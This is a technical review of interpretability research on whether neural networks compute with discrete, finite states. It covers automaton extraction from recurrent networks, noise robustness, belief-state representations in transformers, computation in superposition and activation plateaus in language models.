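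Two strings lead to the same state if every continuation gives the same answer for both. In the parity machine, the strings 1 and 0111 lead to the same state because both contain an odd number of ones. A language is a set of strings, and it is called regular if a finite-state machine can recognize it. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, explains that this rule gives a unique smallest machine for every regular language. A network could therefore produce thousands of different hidden vectors and still run the parity machine, as long as the vectors fall into two groups and the rest of the computation treats all vectors within a group alike.

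### Extracting a machine from a trained network

The traditional way to extract a finite-state machine from a network is to run the network on many strings, record its hidden vectors, and divide the space they occupy into regions, each of which becomes a state. The researcher then records which state each symbol leads to from each state, and merges states that give the same outputs for every possible continuation.

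The oldest way to draw the regions is with a grid that cuts each dimension into equal intervals. With 50 dimensions and two intervals in each, the grid has $2^{50}$ cells, about a quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that this method did not extract a complete machine within 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost none of the strings of length 1,000. They were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but with so many cells, nearly every recorded vector may have been alone in its cell.

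Clustering methods such as k-means group nearby vectors instead. Two vectors in the same cluster may then move to different clusters when the network reads the same symbol, but a state in a deterministic machine can have only one next state for each symbol. According to Marzouk, extraction programs commonly resolve these conflicts by keeping the most frequent transition.

Weiss and colleagues derive the states from how the network classifies strings. They use L\*, an algorithm that learns a machine through two kinds of query, whether a particular string belongs to the language and whether a proposed machine is correct. Running the network on the string settles the first kind. For the second, the researchers compare the proposed machine with a rough partition of the hidden states, which starts as a single region. When the machine and the partition classify a string differently, the researchers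 run the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, L\* uses the string to improve it. Otherwise, the researchers refine the partition. Every state in the final machine therefore reflects a difference in how the network classifies some string.

This method recovered the correct machine in under two seconds from networks trained on each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages. For random languages whose smallest machines have ten states, the extracted machines matched their networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even for strings of length 1,000.

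Other networks had no small machine to extract. One LSTM classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the extraction method found that the network also accepted the invalid address "25.net". After three minutes the proposed machine had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. For networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses, each counterexample made the machine correct for one more level of nesting, up to eight levels. No finite-state machine can recognize balanced parentheses at every depth, so this continued growth in the number of states suggests that the machine is only an approximation for shallow strings.

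Unlike these tests, the method in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018), called quantized bottleneck insertion, runs the network on rounded hidden states. Koul and colleagues trained an autoencoder on recorded hidden vectors, with a middle layer whose units can output only −1, 0 or 1. They then inserted it into the network's loop, so that every hidden vector passed through it before the next step. A second autoencoder rounded the features that the network computes from its input. The rounded hidden vectors serve as the states of a finite-state machine, which standard methods then reduce to its smallest form.

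Koul and colleagues applied this to networks that play Atari games. Where the score fell, they trained the rounded network further to choose the same actions as the original. The ranges in the table cover four sizes of autoencoder.

| Game | Original score | Score after rounding | Score after further training | States in the reduced machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 |
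| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 24–33 |
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 |

The third column measures replaceability, since the network had no chance to adapt to the rounding. Boxing provides the best evidence for discrete memory. Pong, Freeway and Bowling provide weaker evidence, because rounding the memory does little harm if the network barely needs it. The Pong machine chooses each move from the current image alone, the Freeway machine always moves up, and the Bowling machine goes through a fixed sequence of actions whatever is on the screen.

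Space Invaders and Breakout do require memory, and rounding removed most of the score in both. Koul and colleagues attribute the loss that remained after further training to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the rounded network failed to press the fire button after clearing the first board. This failure can't explain the Breakout scores of 25 to 85 before further training, because clearing the first board earns several hundred points.

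### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extraction can produce illusory finite-state machines. By definition, two hidden vectors are in the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, but grids and clusters group vectors by how close they are now.

State vectors that start close together may not stay close. Kolen describes a network with three tanh units that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01. At first they all gave the same output, but by step 17 some gave A and others B, and by step 50 the points had spread over the whole region that the network visits. A smaller ball would delay the split but not prevent it. A machine extracted from such a network therefore seems to move at random between states, although the network is deterministic. Extraction programs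 commonly keep only the most frequent transition, which hides this warning sign.

Kolen also argues that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine a system appears to be. In one example, an observer watches a dot on a turning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). If the wheel turns 30 degrees between observations, the observer writes six r's, then six l's, and so on. Over wheels of many speeds, the records consist of a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Describing all these records requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than any finite-state machine. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce records with three nearly equal runs, which require a still more powerful, context-sensitive grammar.

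The wheel example is a weaker argument about trained networks than it appears, because a wheel receives no input and the grammar describes a whole population of wheels. In a trained network, some partitions fit better than others. One of the Tomita grammars accepts strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. From a single network trained on it, Koul and colleagues obtained the correct four-state machine with 16 rounding units, but a 115-state machine with 8 units. The choice of partition changed the result, as Kolen warned, but the 8-unit partition was measurably worse, since its machine was 96% accurate and the four-state machine was 100% accurate.

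His objection does hold against inferring a network's internals from a good fit. Suppose a network keeps a running count $h$ of the ones it has read and outputs $(1-\cos \pi h)/2$, which is 0 for even counts and 1 for odd ones. The parity machine matches this network on every string, but $h$ increases with each 1, so it never returns to an earlier value. L\* would extract the same two states from this network as from one that really switches between two values.

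It is hard to establish that a finite-state machine matches a recurrent network on all strings. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, for recurrent language models with ReLU units and unlimited precision, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a finite-state machine are equivalent.

### What robustness to noise requires

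Noise affects a network that counts differently from one that switches. Suppose each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the hidden value. In the counting network, these errors accumulate, and after 100 steps their total has a standard deviation of 0.5. This equals the distance from a whole number to the boundary between even and odd, so the answer is wrong nearly a third of the time.

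Now consider a network with a hidden value $x$ and these updates for the symbols 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid:

$$f_0(x) = \sigma\big(10(x - 0.5)\big), \qquad f_1(x) = \sigma\big(-10(x-0.5)\big)$$

Suppose every value below 0.2 counts as *even* and every value above 0.8 as *odd*. A 0 keeps the network in its current region, and a 1 moves it to the other. Wherever the network starts within a region, the new value is below 0.05 if the result is *even* and above 0.95 if it is *odd*. An error of 0.15 after any step therefore leaves the network in the right region, and the next step shrinks the error. With the same random errors as before, the network would almost never make a mistake in 100 steps.

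*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online textbook, states this condition in general form. Each state $q_j$ of the machine needs its own region $X_j$ of hidden vectors, and no two regions may overlap. If the machine moves from $q_j$ to $q_i$ on symbol $k$, then the network's update $f_k$ must satisfy

$$f_k(X_j) \subseteq X_i$$

which means that every point in the first region lands inside the second. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proves that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden space to mimic the states of the smallest machine for that computation. For a robust network, the textbook explains, these states are separate regions with some volume, so that a small disturbance stays inside them.

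This answers Kolen's objection for the networks it covers, because an observer can no longer draw the regions anywhere. His chaotic network fails the condition, since even a tiny ball of points soon spreads across the output boundary. The counting network matches the parity machine perfectly without noise, but noise makes its count unreliable.

Robustness also limits what a network can compute. If a network's hidden values stay within a bounded range and the noise has a fixed size, the network can have only finitely many states that noise won't mix up. Casey concluded that recurrent networks can robustly recognize only regular languages, and later repaired an error in the argument in *Correction to Proof* (1998). Maass and Orponen show in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog models to the power of finite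 automata (finite-state machines). The number of states can still be large. If the noise never exceeds one millionth, a single value between 0 and 1 can represent about 500,000 distinguishable states.

Noise without an upper limit is more damaging. Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that it prevents recurrent networks from recognizing many regular languages. For example, if noise flips the parity machine's state with a probability of 0.001 per step, the answer after 1,000 steps is right only 57% of the time, because no later symbol can reveal the mistake.

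Training does not guarantee robustness either. Rounding errors are tiny, and a network may only process short strings, so it need not correct larger errors. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can become true finite automata with long enough training. They attribute this to attractors, which are sets of hidden values that the network moves towards from nearby values. Das and Mozer, however, considered the continuous dynamics of ordinary networks a poor match for discrete states and built a clustering step into training. A researcher can test a given network by disturbing its hidden state and checking whether the state returns to its region before the next symbols make the error worse.

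### What one analog unit adds

The theory also shows how much computing power depends on the absence of noise. A recurrent network whose units output only 0 or 1 has finitely many states, so it is a finite-state machine. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021) examines the effect of adding analog units, which can output any value from 0 to 1 and have fractions as weights, to such a network.

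With one analog unit, the network can recognize some languages that are not context-free, which no finite-state machine with a stack can recognize. But it still can't check whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. With two analog units, it can do that and everything else a deterministic machine with a stack can do, including matching parentheses. With three, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.

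The extra power comes from storing information in the digits of a number. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe a construction that writes a string of bits as a fraction in base 4. To add a bit $b$, it replaces the stored value $y$ with $(y+b)/4$. Starting from 0, the bits 1, 0 and 1 give 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.265625. The latest bit is 1 exactly when $y$ is at least 0.25, and reversing the formula recovers the earlier bits. But after 30 bits, the first contributes only about $10^{-18}$, so even very slight noise erases it. Šíma notes that a fixed limit on precision would reduce these networks to finite automata again.

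Some trained networks go beyond finite-state behavior on inputs of the lengths researchers test. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages through the movement of their activations. A machine with a few states would not capture how such a network generalizes, even though finite precision must eventually limit the network.

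### Recovering programs from hidden states

If a network's hidden states are bits or integers, we should be able to turn the network into ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to do this automatically on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or integers. For each task, they searched for a small recurrent network with perfect test accuracy and simplified its weights. They then checked whether its hidden vectors formed tight clusters, which they read as bits, or a regular lattice, which they read as integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, they searched for simple formulas that reproduce the network's transitions and wrote them as a Python program.

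The method produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of the 62 tasks, including parity. In the network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden vectors fell into four tight clusters. These clusters represent two bits, the current digit of the sum and the carry, as in addition by hand.

Some of the 32 successes are better evidence of discrete computation than others. Fifteen of the tasks require only copying, adding or subtracting inputs. When a network adds integers, its hidden vectors lie on a lattice because its inputs do, and the same network might add 2.5 as easily as 2. The binary adder is more convincing because it must map many different input histories to the same four clusters.

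Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the hidden states nearly formed a finite-state machine, but noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong integers into the transition table, so the search for a formula failed. This happened on the task of subtracting one absolute value from another. Other networks stored information in continuous variables, which the method could not express, so it failed on the tasks of finding the most frequent number so far. A program could solve these tasks with integer counters, so a task can have a simple discrete solution that training does not find.

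The success rate of 32 out of 62 does not estimate how many networks compute discretely, because Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they say that many of the failures were narrow. A better rounding method might fix some of these narrow failures, but the networks with continuous variables would need a different kind of program.

### Beliefs about a finite process

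Prediction is harder to explain with finite states. Even when a process with a few hidden states generates the data, the best predictor may need infinitely many states, because it has to track the probability of each hidden state.

Consider a source with two hidden states, A and B. It outputs a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each output it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who sees only the outputs can hold a belief $\eta$, a row of two numbers that give the probabilities of A and B. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the ideal update after an output $x$ as

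$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, outputs $x$ and moves to state $j$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of the numerator and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For this source,

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}$$

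An observer who starts at (0.5, 0.5) and sees a 1 gets (0.37, 0.13), then divides by the sum to get (0.74, 0.26). A second 1 raises the probability of A to 0.835, and a 0 then lowers it to 0.547. If the same outputs arrive in the order 0, 1, 1, the probability of A ends at 0.772, because recent outputs affect the belief more. The eight possible strings of three outputs lead to eight different beliefs, and longer strings lead to many more.

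Rounding these beliefs to the source's two states would make the predictions much worse. An observer who is certain of A and then sees a 0 still gives A a probability of 0.9 at the next step, because only a switch could have changed the state. If the observer rounds that back to 1, no later output can change the belief. Rounding to the nearest hundredth requires at most 75 values and keeps the predicted probability of the next output within 0.04 of the ideal one. A finite-state machine can therefore predict this source well, but its states represent degrees of belief rather than the source's two states.

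Shai and colleagues looked for such beliefs in a transformer trained on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs are points in a triangle, and for this source they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities in each belief, and the result closely matched the fractal. The match emerged gradually during training and held on the 80% of inputs left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce a fractal from just any activations.

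For this source, the probabilities of the next token largely determine the belief, and every good predictor has to represent those probabilities anyway. A second experiment separates beliefs from next-token probabilities by using a source that repeatedly outputs two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ. An ideal predictor of this source has 36 beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%. The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations of all layers.

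The two sources also show that a finite set of states can describe ideal prediction exactly for some data but not for other data. The ideal predictor for the XOR source has 36 states, compared with the source's own five hidden states, while the ideal predictor for the fractal source has infinitely many.

A network can predict well without representing beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without a linear representation, so the pattern is a finding about what training produces. They also cite work that found the same geometry in trained recurrent networks. Their regression shows that the beliefs are present in the activations, but they did not test whether the transformer computes each belief from the previous one, as the formula does. They also did not run the transformer with rounded beliefs, which would show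 how many distinct values it needs.

Both sources are tiny compared with natural language. Shai and colleagues expect a full map of beliefs about realistic text to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form.

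## Superposition and its need for on/off features

A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions has to carry information about far more properties of a text than it has dimensions. Superposition makes this possible, but the overlap between feature directions creates noise. Most theories of how networks compute despite this noise assume that features are on or off.

### Storing more features than dimensions

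Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list $x$ of feature values into a vector $h$ with fewer dimensions, and then to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. A feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so active features varied in strength.

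A network with two dimensions for five features stored more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was 0 on 80% of inputs, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

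Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. Here $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. But if each feature is independently active on 10% of inputs, both are active on only 1%. The pair therefore stores graded values well as long as its features rarely occur together.

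Another problem with the pentagon is that its neighboring directions are only 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, a feature active at 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbor. This unwanted contribution is called *interference*. Elhage and colleagues explain that a negative bias lets the network discard small amounts of it. A bias of −0.31 removes the interference completely, but it also turns a true value of 0.3 into 0.

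The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer could in principle store a very large number of features if few are active at once.

### How much noise a reading contains

Suppose that a network has 1,000 dimensions and random feature directions of length 1, and that it reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. If the feature has value $a$ and ten others are active at 1, the reading is

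$$a + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \phi \cdot \phi_j$$

Each dot product in the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. The sum of all ten has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule, that interference is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ active features in $d$ dimensions.

If the feature is either 0 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 gives the wrong answer only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, about once in 3.5 million readings. If the feature can instead take values in steps of 0.1, and the network rounds each reading to the nearest step, the answer is wrong whenever the noise exceeds 0.05 in either direction, about 62% of the time. To make the graded reading about as reliable as the on/off one, the noise would have to shrink to a tenth of its size, which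 would take 100,000 dimensions.

Even with on/off readings, an error becomes more likely as a network makes more of them. With a million inactive features, the same threshold would produce at least one false alarm on about a quarter of inputs. Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to compute a whole family of outputs correctly at once when every feature is 0 or 1. For the AND of every pair among a million features, ten of them active, their leading-order formula gives about 2,200 dimensions when the threshold is midway between the sums for one and two active inputs.

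A network with many layers also has to stop noise from accumulating. A cutoff such as JumpReLU's removes noise from inactive features, but an active feature that has a value of 1.1 instead of 1 keeps its error. A step function removes noise from active features too, because it turns every value above the threshold into exactly 1. Both functions erase graded values below the threshold, and the step function also erases all differences above it. A network that removes noise with thresholds is therefore better suited to on/off features than to graded ones.

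Interference comes from other active features, not from an outside source, so there are ways to deal with it besides thresholds. In the example, if a decoder knew which eleven features were active, the 1,000 numbers in the activation vector would determine all eleven strengths exactly. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), solving an optimization problem for each input can, under suitable conditions, recover real-valued features exactly, and the number of dimensions needed grows only about in proportion to the number of active features. With one fixed linear map and a limit on the worst error, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Superposition can therefore preserve graded values that a single linear map cannot recover accurately.

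### Computing many ANDs at once

To store a feature, a network only has to keep it readable, but computing a new feature requires a nonlinear step, and any error in the result carries into the next layer's input. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, using a task they call Universal AND. A network receives a list of on/off features, only a few of which are on, and has to make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout.

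The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features uses one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$, per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 features. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two features in its subset are on. We can then read the AND of two features by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are on, every one of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron fires only when other active features happen to be in its subset, which is rare enough to keep the average near 0.

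For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the input features are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. These rates describe the limit of very large networks. According to the survey, the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, which for a million features is already about 25 billion.

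Like the wheels-and-windows neuron, the construction computes AND only if features are 0 or 1. If two features are present at 0.4 and 0.5 and nothing else is active, all the neurons for that pair stay inactive.

Deeper networks depend even more on features being either on or off. Errors can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer between successive layers of ANDs. This layer takes a noisy encoding of a list of 0s and 1s and returns an encoding of the same list with less interference. It works because the only two correct values are far apart. A layer couldn't correct a reading of 0.63 like this if the true value might be 0.60 or 0.65. With correction, a network of width $d$ can emulate a Boolean circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ on nearly all inputs that keep the circuit sparse, using twice as many layers as the circuit. Researchers have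 tested whether language models correct errors like this. If they do, small disturbances of their activations should barely change their outputs.

The theory needs features whose values cluster, with a gap between on and off, and a yes-or-no definition doesn't guarantee that gap. Suppose points are spread over a square, with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, and the two features are "$x_1$ is positive" and "$x_2$ is positive". Each feature is clearly on or off, but some points lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so no continuous layer can output nearly 1 on one side and nearly 0 on the other. Hänni and colleagues go too far in stating that no ReLU layer can make the AND of these features linearly separable, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is positive exactly when both are. But the smaller coordinate may be 0.001, and slight noise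 would then reverse the answer.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND linearly readable. Fitting a linear readout for an AND therefore doesn't show that training built it or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to binary features as the first limitation of their framework, and consider it plausible that continuous features are common in real networks.

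### A limit on how many features a layer can compute

A layer can compute far fewer features than it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider an architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to distinguish the lists. A set of $m'$ ANDs can be ordered in $m'!$ ways, and distinguishing these orders takes about $m' \log m'$ bits. If each weight has a constant number of bits and the layers are square matrices, the network needs on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. For a million ANDs, the orders alone require about 18.5 million bits, so a single square matrix of 16-bit weights would need about 1,100 neurons.

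The bound implies that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features of this kind, although they can store exponentially many in $n$. It applies to an architecture that must handle every list, so a particular list may need fewer neurons.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the bound, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. Each feature has a random set of neurons as its code. To decode a feature, the network averages the neurons in its code, which gives a value near 1 if the feature is on and near 0 if it is off. A threshold at ½ then recovers the exact bit. To compute an AND, the network routes both inputs to the same code, where each neuron adds them and subtracts 1. Further thresholds remove all the noise, so the network can chain any number of these blocks without accumulating error.

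Both results assume Boolean features, but the lower bound also applies to networks that compute the smaller of two graded values. This is because the bound comes from counting functions, with no assumption about how a network computes them, and the smaller of two values is their AND when both are 0 or 1. The construction does not extend to graded values because its thresholds would destroy them. It is also practical only for very sparse inputs. The basic version allows two active features, and allowing $v$ multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of $v2^v\log m$, where $m$ is the number of input features. For ten active features, $v2^v$ alone is 10,240. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their results do not fully capture the continuous nature of modern models.

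### Codes in trained networks

We could learn little about real networks from either construction if training never produced anything similar. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for shared codes in small networks they had trained on Boolean formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs. They sorted the weights into positive, negative and zero, then checked whether the inputs to the same AND had positive weights on the same neurons. This happened much more often than expected by chance. In some networks, they could recover the whole formula from the weights alone. Accuracy broke down as formulas grew too large for the codes to fit.

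Adler and colleagues studied only Boolean functions, partly because they are easy to generate and measure. The networks used what they call "soft Boolean logic" rather than exact logic. A neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - b)$ on real numbers, where $b$ is whatever value suits the sizes of the inputs. The signs of the weights therefore do not fully determine what a neuron computes. For inputs of 0 and 1, a neuron with $b = 1$ fires only when both are on, while one with the same signs but $b = 0.5$ fires when either is on.

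Another trained network fits the theory even less well. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of ReLU neurons and a linear readout on the Universal-AND task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them on, and 1,000 neurons. The inputs were not in superposition, so only neurons were scarce. Every neuron in the trained network read every input and contributed to every output, whereas each neuron in the construction of Hänni and colleagues reads only a small subset of the inputs.

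Each neuron's weights took roughly two values, for example 0.1 and −0.25, arranged apparently at random. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups by their weights on that pair. The table shows each group's output when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

| Group's weights on the pair | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
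| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying the result by four gives the AND, which is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it. A different combination of the same four groups gives XOR or any other function of the two inputs.

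Newgas estimates that the dense solution has less noise than the sparse one when few inputs are active, because it averages over more neurons. Weight decay also favors spreading a computation out. The network learned the dense solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own neuron. When ten or more inputs were active, the network tended to fail, and in some cases it output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

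This result is weaker evidence against the sparse construction than it seems. The construction connects each neuron to an input with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, which is meant to be small. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and natural logarithms, the probability is 0.67, so even the sparse network would have most of its possible connections at this size. The experiment does show that a correct list of the 4,950 AND gates a network computes can be a poor description of its parts. No neuron or small group of neurons is the AND of inputs 1 and 2, and ablating one neuron would disturb every output a little. The circuit also doesn't push intermediate inputs to 0 or 1. By the arithmetic behind the table, two inputs of 0.5 produce an output of 0.6, which a later layer would still have to convert to on or off.

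### Superposed circuits with graded values

All these tasks have Boolean inputs, so they don't show whether networks can compute in superposition with graded inputs. Elhage and colleagues gave a small example of this in 2022, a network that learned to compute the absolute values of sparse features while sharing neurons among them. A later claim was that a network with 50 neurons could compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the network's advantage to an unintended term in the task that mixed the features together.

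Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that term in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Each of their 100 features was 0 on 98% of inputs and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. When they trained with the usual squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 about equally well.

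The network gave each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The code identifies the feature, and the size of the activations carries its value. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature's code, the second feature always had the largest output. The network therefore has a discrete set of features, each with a graded value. Because the codes overlap, outputs leak into the many features that should be 0. The network reduces this leakage by shrinking its outputs, so a positive input comes out at about 0.81 times its true value.

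This network has a single layer, and on average only two features are active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also cite a construction by Gibson that passes a continuous input through one of many superposed circuits without error, provided exactly one circuit is active. Graded values are harder to maintain when several circuits run at once over many layers.

A circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector at each layer illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that the vector has length at most 1 and that an on/off indicator $\alpha$ says whether the circuit is in use. If $y$ is a coordinate of the rotated vector, the layer can output

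$$\text{ReLU}(y + 2\alpha - 1) - \alpha$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this equals $y$. When $\alpha$ is 0, it equals 0, even if interference has made $y$ slightly different from 0. So the indicator $\alpha$ protects unused circuits from noise, and a step function can reset $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 at every layer.

Nothing removes errors from the vector while the circuit is in use. A rotation preserves the length of an error, so errors accumulate as they did in the recurrent network that counted ones. If every layer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, the total after nine layers is 0.3, or typically about 17 degrees for a vector of length 1. The network could correct the vector at each layer by rounding it to the nearest of eight directions, but it would then be computing with eight states instead of a continuous angle. Rounding would work because the directions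 are 45 degrees apart and one layer's noise is only about 6 degrees.

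## Stable regions of activation space

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested whether a language model corrects errors as Hänni and colleagues' construction does. They rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

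This flatness may have a simpler explanation than error correction. A commenter on their report pointed out that any model that behaves correctly and represents features linearly should show it, even without superposition. A model whose predictions changed sharply with every slight variation in its input would often be wrong. Whether the flat areas have sharp edges matters more for discreteness, because areas with sharp edges could act like the states of a machine.

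### Mixing the activations of two prompts

Janiak and colleagues looked for such edges with the mixing experiment described earlier, gradually changing one prompt's activation into another's and plotting the relative change in output. They used two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion.

In the smallest Qwen2 model, the curve for the two prompts about the house at the end of the street stayed low, jumped and leveled off. The curve for two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the house prompts lie in two different *stable regions* (also called activation plateaus) and that the similar prompts probably share one. The second conclusion also requires the total change in output to be small. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts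 differed less, perhaps because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were steeper in larger models of both families. The curves were nearly straight in OLMo models with random weights and grew steeper during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the regions. Maps of the plane through three activations changed from a smooth gradient to distinct patches, and a few of these seemed to split as training continued.

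Many of these regions may correspond to tokens. A straight curve has a slope of 1 throughout, and a steep jump has a much higher maximum slope. In the smallest Qwen2 model, pairs of passages with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common, as with "And when the" and "how much I am in the". Pairs with a maximum slope above 10 ended in different tokens. Tokens are discrete, and a model does not normally receive an activation halfway between "very" and "in", so a jump between the two is weak evidence about how the model handles quantities that vary continuously in real text. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, mixing activations after the seventh layer instead of the first gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

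Stable regions also differ from the regions that individual neurons define. The network switches to a slightly different formula each time a ReLU-like gate changes sign, which divides activation space into many small cells called polytopes. Between the two ends of a typical mixture, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the smallest model's last layer changed sign, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary. Janiak and colleagues conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. But they compared only the two ends, so their count doesn't show whether the gates changed sign inside the regions or all together at the boundary.

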